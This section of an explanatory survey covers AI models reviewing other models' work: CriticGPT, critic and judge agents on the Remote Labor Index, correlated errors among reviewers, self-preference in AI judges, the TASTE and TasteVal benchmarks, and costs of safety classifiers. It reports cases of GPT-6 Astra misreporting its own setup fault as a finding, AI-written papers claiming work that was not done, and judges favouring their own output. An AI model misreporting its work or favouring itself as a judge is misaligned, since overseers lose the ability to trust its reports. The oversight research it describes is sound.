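*LeanPRM* (2026) aims for some of the benefit of checking proofs in Lean without translating every new proof. Its developers used Lean once, before training, to label the steps of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language, then trained verifiers on the labels. These verifiers outperformed ones trained on a well-known set of human labels on four of five benchmarks. The gain may come partly from training on proofs rather than from Lean's accuracy, because the developers did not test labels from a language-model judge on the same proofs. All the wrong steps were mistakes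 made by Claude, which may not cover the errors of other generators. The finished verifier is still a learned model that reads prose, so Lean's guarantee applies to its training labels but not to its verdicts.

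## A second language model reviewing open-ended work

A market report, a ring design or a research plan has no answer key, and a proof assistant can't check it. For such open-ended work, developers often have one model write and others review. A reviewer can send objections back to the writer, block a poor output or advise the person who will use it.

The Dutch startup Vera sells a product of this kind. According to IO+'s *New platform pits Claude, Chat GPT, and Grok against each other* (2026), Claude writes the first response, OpenAI's GPT checks the facts, xAI's Grok looks for weak arguments and Perplexity searches the web to verify the sources. Users can see where the models disagreed. The article gives no error rates, so it is not evidence that such chains are reliable.

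### What reviewers catch and what they invent

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early reviewer model that OpenAI trained to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written programs and described each one as a reviewer would, which gave OpenAI code with known errors. CriticGPT then wrote critiques, contractors compared them, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model to write more critiques like those the contractors preferred.

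CriticGPT caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. For errors that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's output, contractors preferred the model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did, which can lead a programmer to change correct code. Contractors who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. Critiques that list more problems tend to include both more real bugs and more false ones, so the number of bugs a reviewer catches is hard to interpret without its rate of false reports.

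Reviewers have more trouble with work that is harder to inspect than code. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation, and people judge whether a client would accept the results. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes using a second model as a critic during the work and as a judge at the end.

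The developers added the critic because agents rated their own output too highly. It opened the files, took screenshots and compared the work with the client's brief, and the first agent revised until the critic approved the work or the budget ran out. The developers found that this improved the results, but they don't say by how much. Human judges still accepted only 15.8% of the projects from the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5. The developers had set the budget so that few projects would exhaust it, which suggests that the critic often approved work a client would have rejected.

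For the final judgment, the developers tried replacing people with an agent that opened both the AI's work and a professional's. They set its threshold on four earlier models so that it accepted about 3% of projects, as people did. Then they applied it to two newer models:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

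Even if the judge accepted every project that people accepted, its precision was at most 35% for GPT-5.5 and 44% for Opus 4.8. Nobody had trained these models against the judge. Its calibration failed because the newer models' work was different, and perhaps because that work looked better than it was. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did (rank correlation 0.90), so it could be useful for tracking relative progress.

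Checking open-ended work is not much easier than producing it when both require the same skill. In one project, the client wanted a redesigned bathroom, and GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A reviewer has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect its geometry to discover this, and current agents are weak at operating such software.

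### Why two reviewers protect less than they seem to

An error subtle enough to escape one reviewer is often subtle enough to escape another. Adding a second reviewer therefore helps less than it would if their misses were independent, in which case two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors would both miss only 1%.

Let m be the share of errors that each reviewer misses, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both always miss the same errors. Then

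share missed by both = m² + ρ·m(1 − m)

With m = 10% and ρ = 0.5, the share of errors that both reviewers miss is 1% + 4.5% = 5.5%. The second reviewer therefore catches 45% of the errors the first one missed, while a developer who assumed independence would expect it to catch 90%.

The correlation between pairs of reviewers doesn't determine how much a third reviewer would add. The table shows the share of errors that every reviewer misses under three assumptions. The last two columns both use a correlation of 0.5. In the third column, half of all errors get the same verdict from every reviewer, and the reviewers judge the rest independently. In the last column, errors vary in difficulty following the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model, and reviewers judge each error independently given its difficulty.

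| Reviewers | Independent | Same verdict on half the errors | Errors vary in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.05% | 3.85% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 2.4% |

If 5% of errors fool every reviewer, adding more reviewers can't bring the share of missed errors below 5%. Extra reviewers also add false alarms. The developer can avoid this by requiring several reviewers to agree before acting, but then more errors get through.

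Measurements suggest that language models' errors overlap heavily. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard's questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

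Two accurate models will often agree just because both are right, so raw agreement exaggerates their similarity. Goel, Strüber and colleagues correct for this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Their measure has the form

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. They would both be right on 64% of questions and would give the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so their expected agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 80%, the similarity is about 0.42. (The full version uses the probabilities that the models assign to the options, not just their final choices.)

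Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own. They also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. If that trend continues, reviewers' mistakes will overlap more with those of the models they review, while the remaining errors become harder for people to find. The cause may be shared training data and methods. Separately trained image generators also shared many of their flaws.

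These studies mostly used questions with a fixed set of answers, because agreement is easy to measure there. The closest figure for judges is the finding cited by Gupta and Joshi that nine leading ones were worth about two independent votes. For n verdicts with an average correlation of ρ, the usual formula for the number of independent votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Setting this to 2 for nine judges gives a correlation of about 0.44, close to the 0.5 in the example.

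Using models from different companies, as Vera does, should help somewhat, since Lu and colleagues found that checking worked best across model families. A company could measure how much it helps by planting known errors in documents and counting the ones that every reviewer misses. Two reviewers that each miss 10% of 200 planted errors would miss about two of the same errors if their misses were independent, and eleven if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. The test would be informative only if the planted errors resembled the ones the writer makes.

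### Preference for their own output

A reviewer may also be too lenient because it is judging its own work. Showing this bias requires an independent measure of quality, since the reviewer may have given its own work a high score because the work is better.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own text from that of people and other models more often than chance. When the team fine-tuned models to get better at this, the models' preference for their own text increased along with their accuracy. Removing the writer's name is therefore not enough to make a review blind, because the model may recognise its own style.

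Even a model without this bias may judge its own work badly. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier pilot experiment from the same project, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was evaluating. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities instead of a fault in its setup.

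The results of a Carnegie Mellon University test, reported by Inc. Russia, are also harder to interpret because the reviewing model judged its own papers along with the others. Nine AI systems each wrote papers on 15 open scientific problems, and GPT-6 Astra judged all 135. It found breaches of scientific integrity in 114, most often claims to have done work that the system had not done. Of the 21 papers without breaches, 11 were by GPT-6 Astra, six by OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol and four by Claude Opus 5.5.

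GPT-6 Astra may well have written the most honest papers, but it was also the judge, and it would have produced the same ranking if it favoured its own work and that of a close relative. Human scientists agreed with its judgements about the direction of the research in every case, and about scientific quality in roughly two thirds of cases. Comparing how often they disagreed about its own papers and about other papers would give better evidence of bias than the overall rate.

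### Judging research proposals

Research proposals are an extreme case of open-ended work, because their value may not be clear for years and experts often disagree about it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. A model that could do this might replace some of the feedback researchers give each other.

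The team built the benchmark in three stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that an evaluation's designers had not thought of.
2. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them rated each set of three, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
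3. The team kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs.

This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. The best of 19 models, Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Other researchers agreed with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. Most other leading models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, although both did well on general tests of AI agents.

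Baig and colleagues identified two causes of the models' errors. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so the final scores are averaged over both orders. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although both they and the researchers had been told not to focus on this. Fit to the question appeared to drive 42% of the models' written justifications when both proposals answered the same question, and 5% when the questions differed.

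This second bias seems to account for much of Fable 5's shortfall. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, when guessing would get about nine. When the team removed the question from the prompt, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. A consistent bias like this can push a model below chance, although with only 18 pairs, Fable 5's low score on them could also be partly luck.

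### How much the TASTE scores can show

With 92 pairs, the score of a model that guesses has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so it would fall between roughly 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Fable 5's 60% is at the edge of that range, and it was the best score among 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, the chance of at least one getting 55 or more pairs right would have been about one in two.

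The real uncertainty is probably larger, since some proposals appear in up to ten pairs and one unusual judgment of a proposal can affect every pair it appears in. Still, there is some evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it was allowed more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both versions. The benchmark is therefore much stronger evidence that models trail experienced researchers than it is for any ranking of the models.

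The human figure also depends on how agreement is measured. Often no other researcher had rated both proposals in a pair, so the team took one score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed them with the original rater. Agreement measured this way was 77%. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had rated both proposals, it was 83%.

Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed about proposals 53% of the time, which is about chance, so neither figure describes how often they agree in general. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments made with strong confidence after discussion, and requiring a two-point difference raised it further. TASTE therefore contains the comparisons experts are most likely to agree on, and it can't show how a model would do on the many closer ones.

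Some of the original disagreement came from mistakes that talking can correct. After analyzing the discussions, the team attributed 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to one being unaware of earlier work. But it attributed 23% to different expectations about how well a technique would work or how future AI would behave, and 21% to different views of what makes a proposal valuable, which a reviewer can't be simply right or wrong about.

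Disagreement also limits the score that even an ideal model could reach. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each researcher finds it with probability a, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

which equals 77% when a is about 87%. A perfect judge would match the labels only 87% of the time, and a model that matched them 60% of the time would really be right about 64% of the time. These assumptions are rough, but the model would still be far behind the researchers.

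The team's method of producing proposals may have made the test harder for models. Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals and repeatedly selected the most promising ones for the benchmark. Proposals with weaknesses it could recognise were therefore less likely to reach the benchmark, and other models with similar judgment may also have missed the weaknesses that remained. The experiment didn't include human-written proposals for comparison.

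A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal, while the models used few tokens and could not search the web. This is a good reason not to treat 77% as the limit of human judgment, but it doesn't explain why the models did worse than people who also had little time.

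Models do better when they can test their ideas. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design a series of experiments for eight AI research tasks, while a separate coding agent ran each experiment and reported the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's score with less than half the computing time for experiments, an estimated 2.3-fold advantage (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

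The two benchmarks measure different abilities, so the results don't conflict. In TasteVal, a bad idea leads to a bad result, and the model can then try something else. In TASTE, the model must predict an expert's opinion from the text alone, without feedback. A reviewer that can run the code or inspect the 3D model is closer to the first situation, while one that only reads a report is closer to the second.

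### The cost of screening every response

Developers also use safety classifiers to screen the outputs of deployed models for dangerous content. This task is narrower than judging quality, but the classifiers screen a vast number of ordinary conversations, so even a small rate of false refusals affects many of them, and a modest amount of extra computation per conversation adds up to a large total.

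Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported that an early version increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), also from Anthropic, reported a refusal rate of 0.05%. Some of those refusals were presumably justified, so the false refusal rate should be lower.

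The newer system also needed only one fortieth as much computation as a single large classifier that read every exchange in full. Most of the saving comes from screening in two stages. The first classifier reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second, which uses far more computation. To take hypothetical percentages, if the first classifier uses 1% as much computation per exchange as the second and passes on 1.5% of exchanges, the average computation per exchange is 1% + 1.5% = 2.5% of what the second uses, or one fortieth. The system also uses small classifiers that read the main model's internal activity, which the model has already computed to write its response.

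Even a refusal rate of one in 2,000 can mean that most refusals are mistakes. If one exchange in 10,000 were dangerous and the classifiers caught them all, only a fifth of the refusals would be justified.
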